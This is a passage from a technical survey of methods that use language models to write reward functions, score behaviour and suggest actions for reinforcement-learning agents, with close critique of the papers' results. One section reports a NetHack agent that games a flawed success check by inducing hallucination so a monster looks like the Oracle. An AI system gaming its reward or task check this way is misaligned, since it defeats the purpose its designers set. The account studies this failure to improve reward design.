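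CARD trains on the first reward function and stores the resulting attempts, both successful and failed. When the model revises the function, CARD recalculates the reward each stored attempt would have earned under the new version. Successful attempts should earn more than failed ones. If too few do, CARD skips training and sends the model a description of what went wrong, with details of two of the attempts.

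Sun and colleagues report that CARD uses two rounds with one query each, compared with five rounds of 16 queries each for Eureka. CARD performed about as well as expert-written rewards or better on ten of 12 tasks from Meta-World and ManiSkill2, and clearly better on three.

The check can pass a function that causes reward flooding, because it compares the average reward per step while the agent maximises its total reward. It uses the average because successful attempts often end early, and long failures could otherwise collect more reward. In the earlier example of a bonus of 0.02 per step, reaching the goal on the tenth step gives a total of 1.10, or 0.11 per step, while circling for 600 steps gives about 2.0, or 0.003 per step. The check ranks the success far above the failure, but an agent that trains on this reward will learn to circle. CARD would detect the problem only after the training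 run.

The check also needs both successes and failures to compare, so it doesn't work if the first policy never succeeds, which is likely on a hard task.

### Doing without a human-written score

Eureka needs a task score, and for some tasks a good score is nearly as hard to write as a good reward. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) tried to remove this requirement in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. Their system, LEARN-Opt, gives the language model a plain-English description of the robot and the goal, without source code or a score. The model writes three evaluation programs, each of which ranks the trained policies by a different measure of success that the model devised, and a majority vote picks the winner of each round.

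They used a small, cheap model, gpt-4.1-nano, on five tasks in Isaac Lab, the successor to Isaac Gym. They ran ten searches per task, each with five rounds of eight candidates, or about 400 training runs per task. They also ran Eureka ten times on the same tasks with the same model and number of candidates. The table gives the results on four seeds that neither search had used.

| Task and measure | Default human reward | Eureka: best / average search | LEARN-Opt: best / average search |
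|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52 / 5.02 | 3.40 / 5.59 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34 / 0.54 | 0.39 / 0.75 |
| Ant, forward speed | 7.04 | 7.82 / 5.55 | 8.07 / 5.30 |
| Humanoid, forward speed | 5.79 | 5.90 / 3.99 | 5.42 / 4.46 |
| Cabinet, share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.26 / 0.07 | 0.52 / 0.15 |

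The best of ten searches usually beat the default reward, but for both systems the average search fell below it on all five tasks. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users of these methods should run several searches and keep the best result.

That advice is hard to follow without a measure for ranking the rewards. Cardenoso and Caarls ranked their ten finished rewards with measures they had written themselves. They used the same four seeds that appear in the table, so the "best" figures probably overstate performance slightly.

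LEARN-Opt also did better when it was given a human-written measure. The average search then produced an ant speed of 7.01 instead of 5.30, and the quadcopter's average distance from its target fell from 0.75 to 0.46. The plain-English descriptions also took human work, because Cardenoso and Caarls had to read online documentation and the simulator's source code to assemble them.

### Searching over parts of a reward

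A reward function has a structure (which things to reward) and weights (how much each one counts). The weights alone can matter a great deal. On a cube-picking task, Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4's reward had much the same structure as the expert's but different weights, and it trained a better policy. A search that rewrites the whole program each time can lose good weights while improving the structure, or vice versa.

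R*, a 2025 method, handles the structure of a reward program separately from its numerical parameters. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as recombining pieces of reward programs according to their syntax, then tuning the parameters with the help of preferences.

Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, also tunes each part separately. The language model writes several drafts of every component, such as speed or stability, and the system gives the component an uncertainty score:

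U = 1 − max(S_text, S_semantic)

Here S_text measures how similar the drafts are as text, and S_semantic measures how similar they are in meaning, according to a model trained on code. The language model rewrites components with high uncertainty. Bayesian optimisation then adjusts the numbers in each component by trying values and predicting which ones to try next. The uncertainty score measures only whether the drafts agree, so a mistake the model makes in every draft gets a low uncertainty score.

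Mo reports large gains on the same 29 tasks. The average normalised score on the nine Isaac tasks was 5.62, against 2.66 for Eureka and 1 for the human rewards. On the 20 hand tasks, the success rate was 65.6%, against 55.3% for Eureka and 45.9% for the human rewards.

These numbers are hard to interpret. Eureka caps each task's score at 3, so Mo must have removed the cap to get an average of 5.62, and without it a single outlier can dominate. For instance, eight tasks at exactly human level and one at 42.6 would produce the same average. Mo's ablation also leaves most of the gain unexplained. Tuning the components separately improved the Isaac score by 12.4% over tuning the whole reward together, which suggests that the simpler version already scored about 5.0, nearly twice as much as Eureka. The main text doesn't name the language model or give the number of training runs in a search, and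 the results have no error bars. A stronger language model or a longer search could account for much of the difference.

Liu and colleagues describe MLREF, which keeps a permanent pool of reward components, or modules. Each reward function is a weighted sum of modules from the pool. Between rounds, the language model can add, delete, modify or rewrite modules, using the task description, the environment code and the training results. If all the new versions of the pool perform much worse than the best so far, the system goes back to the previous pool.

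The weights depend partly on the language model's judgement and partly on how closely each module's reward correlated with the task score during training. That correlation is a rough guide at best, since a module's reward may rise simply because the policy has improved for other reasons.

MLREF ran three searches per task with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model. Each search had nine rounds of three candidates, which made 81 training runs per task. Eureka and RF-Agent, a tree-search method, had 80 runs each. Liu and colleagues then trained a policy on each final reward with five seeds. On seven tasks that they class as locomotion, MLREF's average normalised score was 3.29, compared with 2.63 for RF-Agent and 2.14 for Eureka. On ten manipulation tasks, it averaged 0.708, compared with 0.664 for Eureka and 0.651 for RF-Agent.

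Eureka had a higher mean than MLREF on 10 of the 17 individual tasks, though many of the differences were small. MLREF's lead over Eureka in manipulation depends on one task, pouring from a kettle with two hands, which MLREF completed 90% of the time and Eureka 44%. Without that task, Eureka would be slightly ahead. Five seeds on one finished reward are not enough to establish that MLREF is better at manipulation, since another search on the kettle task might have given Eureka a much better reward.

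Liu and colleagues also tested MLREF on three tasks with parts of it removed. Without the pool, performance fell to 73% of the full system's on average, but almost all of the loss came from one block-stacking task whose results varied widely. Replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the older GPT-4o reduced performance to 41%, a larger drop than removing any single part caused. The choice of language model may therefore matter more than the design of the search, which makes it risky to compare methods across papers that used different models.

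They also argue that MLREF improves more steadily, and their plots show Eureka's best candidate getting worse in some later rounds. A bad round wastes training runs but doesn't worsen the final result, since Eureka returns the best reward from any round.

The methods differ a good deal in how much they ask of people and computers:

| Method | What the language model was told | What chose the reward | Training runs per task |
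|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Task description and observation code | The benchmark's task score | Up to 400 over five searches |
| Text2Reward | Expert's description of the environment, sometimes an example reward | No automatic selection; a person can ask for changes | One for each version, repeated to measure variation |
| CARD | Python-style description of the environment | A ranking check on stored attempts, then feedback from training | At most one for each version |
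| LEARN-Opt | Plain-English description of the robot and goal | A vote among programs the model wrote, then human measures across searches | About 400 over ten searches |
| Chain of Uncertain Rewards | Task description | Performance in simulation | Not given in the main text |
| MLREF | Task description and environment code | The benchmark's task score | 81 over three searches |

### The claim of human-level design

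Ma and colleagues call Eureka's reward design "human-level", a claim that depends on which humans they compared it with. They defend the baseline by noting that active reinforcement learning researchers designed the tasks and wrote the rewards for them. They add that the PPO settings had been chosen to make the human rewards work well, which puts Eureka at a disadvantage. They also think it unlikely that GPT-4 had memorised the human rewards, because the benchmarks came out around or after the end of its training data and most of the rewards it wrote correlated only weakly with the human ones.

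These points are reasonable, but the effort was still unequal. Eureka could test up to 400 rewards per task against the same score later used to compare them with the human rewards. The human rewards were ready-made, and their designers may have had other aims, such as smooth movement, that the score doesn't measure. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 89% of reinforcement learning practitioners said their rewards were suboptimal. That is a good reason to automate reward design, but it also means that a benchmark's default reward is not the best an expert could do.

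Eureka's headline results also come from the best of five searches. Cardenoso and Caarls found that an average search did worse than the default reward, but they used a much smaller language model than Eureka did, half as many candidates per round, a newer simulator and a different learning algorithm. In the later experiments by Liu and colleagues, which used a stronger model and the original number of candidates, Eureka's average locomotion score was about twice the human level. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that a large search with a capable model can often find a reward that beats the default on the benchmark's own score.

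A fairer test would give a human expert the same number of training runs, or let a numerical optimiser tune the weights of the human reward. The second option might be a strong competitor, since Mo found that Bayesian optimisation reached good weights 35% faster than asking the language model for them.

Ma and colleagues started Eureka from the human-written reward on several of the hand tasks. The resulting rewards beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka on all of them, even where the human reward was poor. They suggest that people are good at identifying which quantities matter, such as the distance between a hand and an object, but less good at turning them into a formula.

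Another of their experiments raises doubts about the task score, which measures speed. They replaced the automatic feedback with written comments from a person who wanted a simulated humanoid to run more naturally. The resulting policy ran a little slower than the original Eureka policy and so scored lower, but when 20 students compared videos of the two, a large majority preferred the slower one.

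## Games in which the model scores behaviour or names goals

A reward program can use only the quantities a simulator reports, such as a robot's speed or the position of a door, so some goals are hard to express. A user may want an agent that bargains stubbornly, but no variable in the game measures stubbornness. Researchers have therefore asked language models to judge behaviour directly or to suggest goals, mostly in games, where events are easy to describe in text. Nobody checks each judgement, so the results depend on how many mistakes, and what kinds, an agent can tolerate while it learns.

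### Asking whether behaviour fits a description

In the simplest method, the language model reads an account of a finished episode and answers whether it shows the behaviour the user wants. Kwon, Xie and colleagues tested this with GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) in *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023). Each prompt contained a description of the task, the user's wishes, an account of the episode and a yes-or-no question. A short program turned the answer into a reward of 1 or 0. Users could express their wishes through a few labelled examples, or just name a well-known concept such as equality.

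The experiments used three kinds of game. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money and the agent accepts or rejects the offer. If the agent rejects it, neither player gets anything. The user might want the agent to reject any offer below 30%. In matrix games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each make a single choice, and the user wants an outcome such as equal pay-offs. In DealOrNoDeal, two agents negotiate over books, hats and balls for up to 100 steps, and the user wants a negotiating style such as stubborn or competitive.

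The baseline in the Ultimatum Game and DealOrNoDeal was a small model trained on the same labelled examples. In the matrix games, the baseline was GPT-3 without the user's wish in the prompt. The table gives averages over all the wishes tested, with three seeds.

| Game | Correct rewards: baseline / GPT-3 | Trained agent's accuracy: baseline / GPT-3 / true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 67% / 91% | 67% / 90% / 100% |
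| Matrix games | 19% / 61% | 54% / 88% / 100% |
| DealOrNoDeal | 50% / 90% | 33% / 80% / 84% |

GPT-3's main advantage was needing very few examples. With ten examples of the Ultimatum Game, the small model did about as well as GPT-3. With a single example, GPT-3 stayed accurate only if the example came with a short explanation; without one, the accuracy of its rewards fell by about 32 points. In DealOrNoDeal, the small model needed hundreds of extra examples to catch up.

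In the matrix games, some of GPT-3's errors did little harm. It often named only one of two correct outcomes, which lowered its own score but not the agent's, because the agent needed to find only one of them.

A judge can also have high accuracy and still give a useless reward. One DealOrNoDeal style, "versatile", meant never repeating a proposal. About 70% of the agent's negotiations failed this test, so a judge that always answered "no" would have been right 70% of the time. The small model answered "no" 96% of the time. Its accuracy was similar to GPT-3's, but its agent did much worse because it almost never received a reward.

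Kwon and colleagues also asked ten people to choose a style and label three negotiations. On how well each agent matched the style, the participants then rated one trained on their labels 3.7 out of 5 and one trained on the opposite labels 1.6. This is encouraging, but an agent trained on the opposite labels is easy to beat.

The method doesn't solve the problem of sparse rewards, because the agent gets only one number at the end of each episode.

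### Comparing pairs of messages in NetHack

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used a language model to reward events within an episode of NetHack, a game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and collects items. The game displays a short message, such as "The door opens," on 10% to 20% of screens.

To collect messages, the researchers trained ten ordinary agents on the game's score for a billion steps each and recorded 100 episodes every 100 million steps. They then gave pairs of messages to the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, with a prompt to summarise its information about NetHack, analyse the two messages and choose the better one or neither.

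A small network then learned a score r for each message, so that differences in score matched Llama 2's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A's score is 2 points higher than B's, the formula gives an 88% chance that Llama 2 chooses A over B. An answer of "neither" pushes the two scores closer together. Comparing two messages is arguably easier than rating one, because the model doesn't have to keep to the same scale across thousands of queries.

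Motif turns the score into a reward in two steps. Messages below a threshold earn nothing, which removes some of the noise from doubtful choices. The rest earn

r(message) ÷ N^β

where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode and β is a positive constant. The agent therefore earns less and less by triggering the same message. It trains with a version of PPO on this reward, either alone or added to the game's own reward, and makes no further queries to Llama 2.

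One baseline was the same agent trained on only the game's reward, and the other added a bonus from random network distillation (RND), a standard way to reward visits to unfamiliar states. An agent trained on only Motif's reward achieved a higher game score than agents trained to maximise that score, and an agent trained on Motif's reward plus the game's scored higher still. The score-trained agent quickly descended to levels where the monsters were too strong for it, while the Motif agent killed more monsters and lived longer.

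This result depends partly on the game's score. The messages came from agents trained on the score for a total of ten billion steps, and the standard prompt mentioned killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs. Without those hints, Motif still performed well but clearly worse.

Motif also helped with sparse rewards. Three tasks rewarded the agent only for reaching the second, third and fourth levels of the dungeon, respectively. On the easiest task, Motif learned faster than RND, but RND ended with a higher success rate. On the two harder tasks, Motif made substantial progress, while neither baseline ever succeeded. Larger versions of Llama 2 gave higher success rates on the third-level task.

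Changing the prompt changed the agent's behaviour. Compared with the prompt without hints, a prompt asking for gold led to 106% more gold, and one asking for combat led to 150% more kills. A prompt asking the agent to go down the dungeon had a much smaller effect, increasing descents by 17%.

### How Motif's agent hallucinated its goal

The hardest task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level. No earlier method had made real progress on it without human demonstrations. An agent trained with Motif's reward and the task's own reward succeeded about 30% of the time, but Klissarov and colleagues found that it almost never left the first level.

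Instead, the agent waited for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which made the agent hallucinate. Hallucinating players see monsters as other characters. If the agent survived near a monster without attacking it, the monster sometimes looked like the Oracle, and the software counted the task as complete.

An agent trained only on the task's reward never found the hallucination trick, and Motif's reward alone produced sensible play. Combining the two rewards failed because Motif taught the agent to survive for thousands of turns, long enough to exploit a flaw in the task's success check. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition". The guarantee for potential-based shaping does not cover Motif's reward, and it wouldn't have helped here even if it did, because the task's own reward already favoured the hallucination.

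A reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning led the agent to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. With the original prompt and a corrected check, Motif still succeeded, but less often. It would be hard to predict from a prompt's wording which of these behaviours an agent will learn.

### Moving the scoring into training

Motif's dataset is fixed before the agent starts learning, so it may lack messages from parts of the dungeon that the earlier agents never reached. ONI, a 2024 system, removes the separate collection stage. While the agent plays, a language model labels the messages the agent has just seen, and the system keeps updating the reward from those labels. The language model runs on a separate server, so the agent doesn't have to wait for each answer. The simplest version stores each label in a table and looks it up when the message appears again. Other versions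 train a classifier or a ranking model, which can also score messages that the language model hasn't labelled.

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, removed the count N from Motif's reward. N is the number of times a message has appeared, and Motif divided the message's reward by N^β, with β set to 3. A message worth 1 the first time was therefore worth 1/8 the second time and 1/27 the third, and its total could never exceed about 1.2. The count is a strong defence against reward flooding, but it depends on recognising exact repeats, which is much harder with camera images than with short messages.

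Replacing the count with an instruction to the language model to avoid repetitive play worked about as well, but only if the model compared sequences of observations and did so during training. Sequences were necessary because a single message doesn't show whether the agent is repeating itself. When the model made all its comparisons before training, performance collapsed, probably because the agent's behaviour soon moved away from the examples the model had judged.

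### Naming goals in Crafter and Housekeep

A language model can also suggest goals for the agent to try. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) introduced ELLM, in which the model reads a description of what the agent can see and is carrying, then lists sensible goals such as "chop tree". After each action, a second program describes what the agent did. A smaller language model converts this description and each goal into lists of numbers, and the system calculates how similar the description is to each goal. If the highest similarity is above a threshold, the agent earns a reward equal to it. The agent can earn a reward for each goal only once per episode.

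The first test used Codex, a relative of GPT-3 trained on code, in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Crafter normally has one general-purpose action whose effect depends on what the agent is facing. Du and colleagues replaced it with combinations of verbs and nouns, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260 and allowed nonsensical ones such as drinking a furnace. They also made enemies easier to kill and reduced the materials needed to build a table, but the methods ranked the same without these two changes.

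ELLM's agents unlocked an average of about six different achievements per episode across five seeds, with no reward from the game. RND and the other methods that reward novelty averaged fewer than three. An agent with access to the game's list of valid goals averaged about nine.

ELLM often rewarded the wrong things. 65% of the goals Codex suggested were sensible and possible, and 32% of the goals the agent was rewarded for made no sense in the game. ELLM could also reward an attempt to mine stone without a pickaxe, because it checked whether the agent tried the right action in the right place, not whether the action worked.

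The agents still learned with even more errors than this. The worked examples in the original prompt included six of the ten kinds of sensible goal that earned rewards, while a revised prompt included only two. With the revised prompt, the share of rewarded goals that made no sense rose to 55%, but the agents explored about as well as before. This is probably because a nonsensical goal earns a reward only once per episode, so the agent can't collect the reward repeatedly and still has time to pursue useful goals.

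Missing goals did more harm. Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which the agent needs to mine stone. One missing goal in Crafter can block every later goal that depends on it, whereas an omission in the matrix games was harmless because there was another correct answer to find.

ELLM also needs accurate descriptions of what has happened, which came directly from the simulator in the main experiment. Du and colleagues replaced these with captions from a model trained on 847 human descriptions and 900 synthetic ones. The captioning model missed 11% of achievements on average and often triggered rewards for things the agent had not done, especially when two achievements shared a word such as "wood". Across three seeds, ELLM performed worse with these captions but still relatively well.

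To see whether this exploration helped with specific tasks, they trained new agents on seven tasks in Crafter, such as attacking a cow or making a wooden sword. They replaced half of each new agent's random actions with actions from the earlier ELLM policy. ELLM was the only method with some success on every task, though results varied widely between seeds. Continuing to train the earlier policy on the new task worked badly for all the methods.

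In the second test, Housekeep, a simulated robot had to put away five misplaced objects in each of four rooms. Text-davinci-002 answered a yes-or-no question about every pairing of an object with a place. It rejected at least 87% of the wrong places in every room, but the share of correct places it accepted ranged from 50% to 88%. Over five seeds, ELLM beat the novelty methods in three of the four rooms before any training on the real task, and did much better in the two where the language model accepted most of the correct places. Some of the language model's errors were matters of taste. For example, it accepted the living-room table as a place for the vase, but the benchmark's human raters did not.

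### The model as policy and as source of reward

A language model that can score events in a game could also play the game itself. The 2024 paper by Klissarov and colleagues compared these two approaches in four settings, with ten seeds each. For direct play, GPT-4o chose every action, using example solutions, step-by-step reasoning and repeated criticism of its own answers. For scoring, a smaller model compared pairs of observations, as in Motif, and a separate agent learned only from the resulting reward. Llama 3 made the comparisons for text and PaliGemma, a vision-language model, made them for images.

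| Setting | Task | Which did better |
|---|---|---|
| MiniWob-Hard | Short tasks on web pages | About equal |
| Wordle | Guessing a hidden word | Model as source of reward |
| NetHack | Exploring a dungeon | Model as source of reward |
| MetaWorld | Moving a simulated robot arm | Model as source of reward |

GPT-4o did reasonably well only on web pages, where the actions are close to ordinary language. One possible reason for its weaker results elsewhere is that it often could not predict what its actions would do. When asked to predict the next observation, it was right 65% of the time in MiniWob, a web-page benchmark, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack. A model that only provides rewards doesn't need to make such predictions, because the agent learns the effects of its actions through practice.

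That practice also makes the comparison uneven. The agents that learned from rewards had a full training run in each environment, while GPT-4o had only the examples in its prompt. The result shows that agents given a lot of practice with a modest judge beat a stronger model that had not practised. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how newer models would do as policies.

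The paper also compared ways to get a reward from a language model. Pairwise comparison was the only one that worked in all four settings. Asking for a score from 0 to 5 did nearly as well on web pages but much worse in NetHack. Measuring the similarity between an observation and a description of the goal did worst overall.

Reward code depended heavily on extra information. In MetaWorld, code that GPT-4o wrote for camera images gave a success rate of 0% without an expert demonstration in the prompt and 79% with one. When the code could use the robot's measurements, success was 5% without background knowledge about the environment's functions and 76% with it. Eureka and Text2Reward also relied on such help. Comparisons by PaliGemma reached 72% from images without extra information.

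Comparisons also failed when the model misinterpreted the images. PaliGemma's reward produced a success rate of only 15% on a task where the arm sweeps an object into a hole. Fine-tuning PaliGemma on about 100 images captioned by GPT-4o raised success considerably.

Rewards from comparisons may work well because they resemble the ideal potential, which is the best policy's expected return from each state. Klissarov and colleagues wrote a near-optimal Wordle player and found that Llama 3's scores correlated almost perfectly with the player's expected returns. On a small key-and-door grid, the learned reward was high when the agent picked up the key and opened the door, and the agent learned with a fraction of the practice it needed when rewarded only at the goal. But a score that works well as a potential can cause reward flooding if the agent receives it directly at every step.

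### Turning error-prone rankings into a potential

Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, addressed this by rewarding the change in score from one state to the next. This also limits the harm from a language model that contradicts itself. Suppose the model prefers state A to state B with probability p each time it compares them. Fitting scores to many such answers gives a gap of

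r(A) − r(B) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The gap is 2.2 if the model chooses A 90% of the time, 0.85 at 70% and zero at 50%. If the model has no consistent preference, moving between the two states earns nothing. But if it consistently prefers the wrong state, the gap is large and rewards the agent for moving there. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026), the method also departs from true potential-based shaping, so it can teach the agent a worse policy.

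Müller and Kudenko keep the exact form. Their system, VLM-PBRS, shows a vision-language model two pictures and a sentence describing the goal, and asks which picture is closer to it. A network learns a score r from the answers, and the potential is

Φ(s) = 0.9 × 1 ÷ (1 + e^−r(s))

with zero for final states. The potential always stays below 0.9, less than the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Even if an episode ended at the goal and the agent lost its whole potential there, it would still gain at least 0.1 on that step. Whenever the network changes, the system recalculates the shaping reward for every stored step, which avoids mixing old scores with new ones.

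The tests covered seven simulated robot-arm tasks, with five training runs per method. The Meta-World tasks used Ovis2, with 16 billion parameters, and the kitchen tasks used Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion. Each model can run on a single graphics processor. Accuracy was measured by having the models compare pictures from successful attempts. Always choosing the first picture would be right 49.5% of the time.

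| Task | Correct comparisons | VLM-PBRS compared with the sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen: microwave | 75.3% | Faster |
| Kitchen: top burner | 70.2% | Faster |
| Kitchen: light switch | 60.4% | Faster |
| Meta-World: press button | 59.4% | Faster, and better than a human-written reward |
| Meta-World: open window | 54.7% | Faster |
| Meta-World: open door | 48.5% | Slightly better |
| Meta-World: open drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better |

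RL-VLM-F, an earlier method, uses the learned score directly as a reward, whereas VLM-PBRS uses it as a potential. With the sparse reward added, RL-VLM-F did about as well as VLM-PBRS on the window and microwave tasks. On the button, burner and light switch tasks, it interfered with learning, and some of its agents settled on worse policies.

Müller and Kudenko tested how much error the system tolerates by replacing the vision-language model with a program that knew the right answer and flipped it at random. On the door task, over 20 runs per setting, learning became more efficient once at least 60% of the answers were correct. Below 50%, agents tended to learn more slowly at first than agents with the sparse reward alone. Yet even agents that received only wrong answers eventually did better than those with the sparse reward. They suggest that the shaping made the agents explore more, even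 in the wrong direction. If so, some of the gain in the other experiments may come from extra exploration rather than the model's judgement.

The 60% threshold is only a rough guide because real errors aren't random. Ovis2 chose the second picture in at least 80% of comparisons, and in 94% on the window task. Since the system shows pictures in random order, this bias mostly cancels out, as self-contradiction does in the formula above. The few comparisons in which Ovis2 chose the first picture may have provided most of the useful information, which would explain why 54.7% accuracy was enough on the window task.

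### What the models already knew about these games

NetHack and Minecraft have been popular for many years, and players have written detailed public guides to both. Motif's prompt asked Llama 2 to recall what it knew about NetHack, and the revised ELLM prompt told Codex to use its knowledge of Minecraft. These methods are meant to draw on such knowledge, but this makes their results a poor guide to how they would perform in an environment unfamiliar to the language model.

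Kwon and colleagues shuffled which pay-offs belonged to which choices in the matrix games, so that each game no longer matched its textbook version. GPT-3's accuracy fell for most kinds of outcome, and the average benefit of stating the user's wish dropped from 48 to 36 points. The researchers suspect that the standard games were in GPT-3's training data, but they had shuffled the games to guard against bias from the order of the outcomes, not to test for memorisation.

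In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues changed what the colours mean in Wordle and called the new version "Eldrow". The language model's preferences matched good play almost perfectly in ordinary Wordle but very poorly in Eldrow. The match recovered when the researchers added hints about the new rules to the prompt.

Both are small games, and the Eldrow test measured the quality of the reward without reporting how well an agent learned from it. A similar test in NetHack could change what some items and monsters do, then compare agents trained with and without a prompt that explains the changes. The Eldrow results suggest that the explanation would help a great deal, but someone would have to know the new rules well enough to write it.

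## Experiments in which the model proposes actions

A language model can also propose the agent's next action, which could avoid much of the random search that sparse rewards require. Mistakes then matter more, because a bad proposal can lead the agent directly to the wrong place. The methods differ mainly in how closely the agent has to follow the proposals. In all of them the agent still learns its own policy, unlike in SayCan, where a language model chooses among skills that a robot already has.

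### A hint the agent can ignore

The weakest form of advice is an extra item in the agent's observation. Jain and Grossmann (2025), in *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, asked a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 for one action every few steps. Its prompt contained the task, the agent's last five actions and a map of the grid drawn in text characters. The agent then observed

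o′ = {o, h, h_avail}

where o is its usual view, h is the suggested action, and h_avail is 1 if there is a hint at that step and 0 otherwise. PPO trained the agent on the task's own reward, so an agent that gained nothing from the hints could learn to disregard them.

The tests used three tasks from BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written instructions. The agent had to walk to an object, walk to a particular door, or pick up an object identified by its location. "Perfect" hints came from BabyAI's planner.

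| Task | PPO alone | Hint every 5 steps | Hint every 10 steps | Perfect hint every 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to object | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Go to door | 74.2% | 75.0% | 74.3% | 96.4% |
| Pick up object | 17.2% | 29.5% | 18.9% | 42.1% |

The paper's headline gain of 71% is the rise in success rate from 17.2% to 29.5% on the last task. Most of that gain disappeared when hints came every ten steps. The success rate also fell to 20.4% when the agent could read the written instruction as well as the hints, which is odd because extra information shouldn't make the hints less useful. Jain and Grossmann don't give the number of seeds, so chance could explain much of these differences. Their other headline result, that agents learned up to nine times faster, comes from the easiest task, while on the door task they learned 1.2 times faster.

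They also checked 30 of Llama's hints by hand and found that 73% matched the best action. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 86%.

### A prior over actions

A prior binds the agent more tightly, because it affects which actions the agent considers. Yan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, sample several suggestions from a fixed language model, which gives the agent a short list of actions. The agent then chooses from the list according to its own estimates of their value. With a long enough list, the probability of choosing action a is proportional to

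p_LLM(a|s) × e^(Q(s,a)/α)

Here p_LLM is how often the language model suggests the action, Q is the agent's estimate of the return, and a larger α gives more weight to the model's suggestions. Suppose the model suggests heading for the door 90% of the time and fetching the key 10% of the time. Before the agent has learned anything, both actions have the same Q, so it heads for the door 90% of the time. Once it has learned that fetching the key is worth 0.5 and heading for the door is worth 0, it fetches the key 94% of the time if α is 0.1, but about 15% of the time if α is 1.

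A short list makes the prior much stricter than the formula implies. If the language model suggests the right action 1% of the time, a list of five suggestions will include it less than 5% of the time. The agent cannot take an action that the model never suggests, however valuable.

Yan and colleagues tested the idea in three games: household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, cooking in a text version of Overcooked, and crossing a grid with holes in Frozen Lake. They used five random seeds and compared their methods with the same learning algorithms without a prior. They report that priors reduced the data needed by more than 90% in some cases of offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps. ALFWorld and Overcooked suit a language model because their actions are short phrases such as "go to a room". A prior over a robot's joint movements would be much harder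 to get from text.

### A teacher that fades

In LLM4Teach, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023, the agent imitates the language model at first and gradually stops. *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025) describes the method as adding a term to the usual PPO loss:

L(θ) = L_RL(θ) + λ E[ H(π_T(·|s) ‖ π_θ(·|s)) ]

The added term measures the gap between the teacher's action probabilities, π_T, and the agent's, π_θ. Its weight, λ, starts high and falls to zero, after which the agent learns only from reward.

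LLM4Teach later served as a baseline in *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026), where it had a 97.0% success rate on DoorKey layouts that the agents had not seen in training. That result is hard to judge because the paper doesn't state the size of the grid, and plain PPO can solve a small grid almost every time without advice.

### Taking over the controls

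GuidedSAC intervenes most directly, because it changes the action the agent carries out. In *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) use two language models. An advisor, qwen3-vl-plus, analyses recordings of the agent's recent behaviour and decides whether to intervene. If it does, a coder, qwen3-max-preview, turns its advice into a simple rule-based controller. The system adds the controller's output to the agent's own action when actions are continuous, such as the force on a joint, and replaces the agent's action with the controller's when they are discrete.

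The learning algorithm is soft actor-critic (SAC), which can learn from stored steps no matter what chose the actions. PPO would not work here without changes, because when the controller has full control, the probability of each action does not depend on the agent's network. The gradient is then zero, and the agent learns nothing from those steps. The usual remedy is to add an imitation term like the one in LLM4Teach.

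Ma, Pu and colleagues also prove that the agent's policy converges to the best one. Write π for the agent's policy, π̃ for the mixture of agent and controller that actually acts, and V for the expected return from a state. The argument goes as follows:

1. Repeated updates bring the agent's value estimates to the true values for π̃, because each update shrinks the largest error by the factor γ.
2. Shifting the agent's policy towards actions with high estimates gives a new policy that is at least as good as π̃ in every state.
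3. By assumption, π̃ is at least as good as π in every state: V^π̃(s) ≥ V^π(s).

Each new policy is therefore at least as good as the last, and since returns are bounded, the improvement must level off. The proof then assumes that the limit is the best policy. The first two steps also need exact calculations, which neural networks only approximate.

Nearly everything depends on the third step, an assumption that Ma, Pu and colleagues call reasonable because the advisor can always decide not to intervene when the agent is doing well. But this requires the advisor to recognise when its advice would make things worse, and a model that gives bad advice may not be good at that. I find the fixed cutoff for all guidance more reassuring, because after it the algorithm is ordinary SAC with some old data in its memory.

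GuidedSAC beat three methods that reward novelty, including RND, on four small text-based games. On two of them, Taxi and CliffWalking, the language model wrote an optimal controller at the outset, so the agent only had to learn a finished solution. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. Plain SAC learned to save energy by staying still, and SAC with RND found a way up after 80,000 steps. GuidedSAC succeeded as soon as the controller intervened, at 50,000 steps.

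The hardest test was a simulated humanoid with 17 joints. GuidedSAC learned more slowly than plain SAC at first but overtook it after about 700,000 steps, and its humanoid ran more naturally. The guidance that helped was a regular, wave-like motion of the legs. However, the researchers had written that idea into the advisor's prompt, with an instruction to get it right before suggesting anything else. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of the language model's knowledge of walking than it seems. The paper doesn't report the number of seeds for any of these tests.

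### The same bad advice in three designs

Suppose that in the grid with a key, a door and lava, the language model suggests walking straight to the door before the agent has the key.

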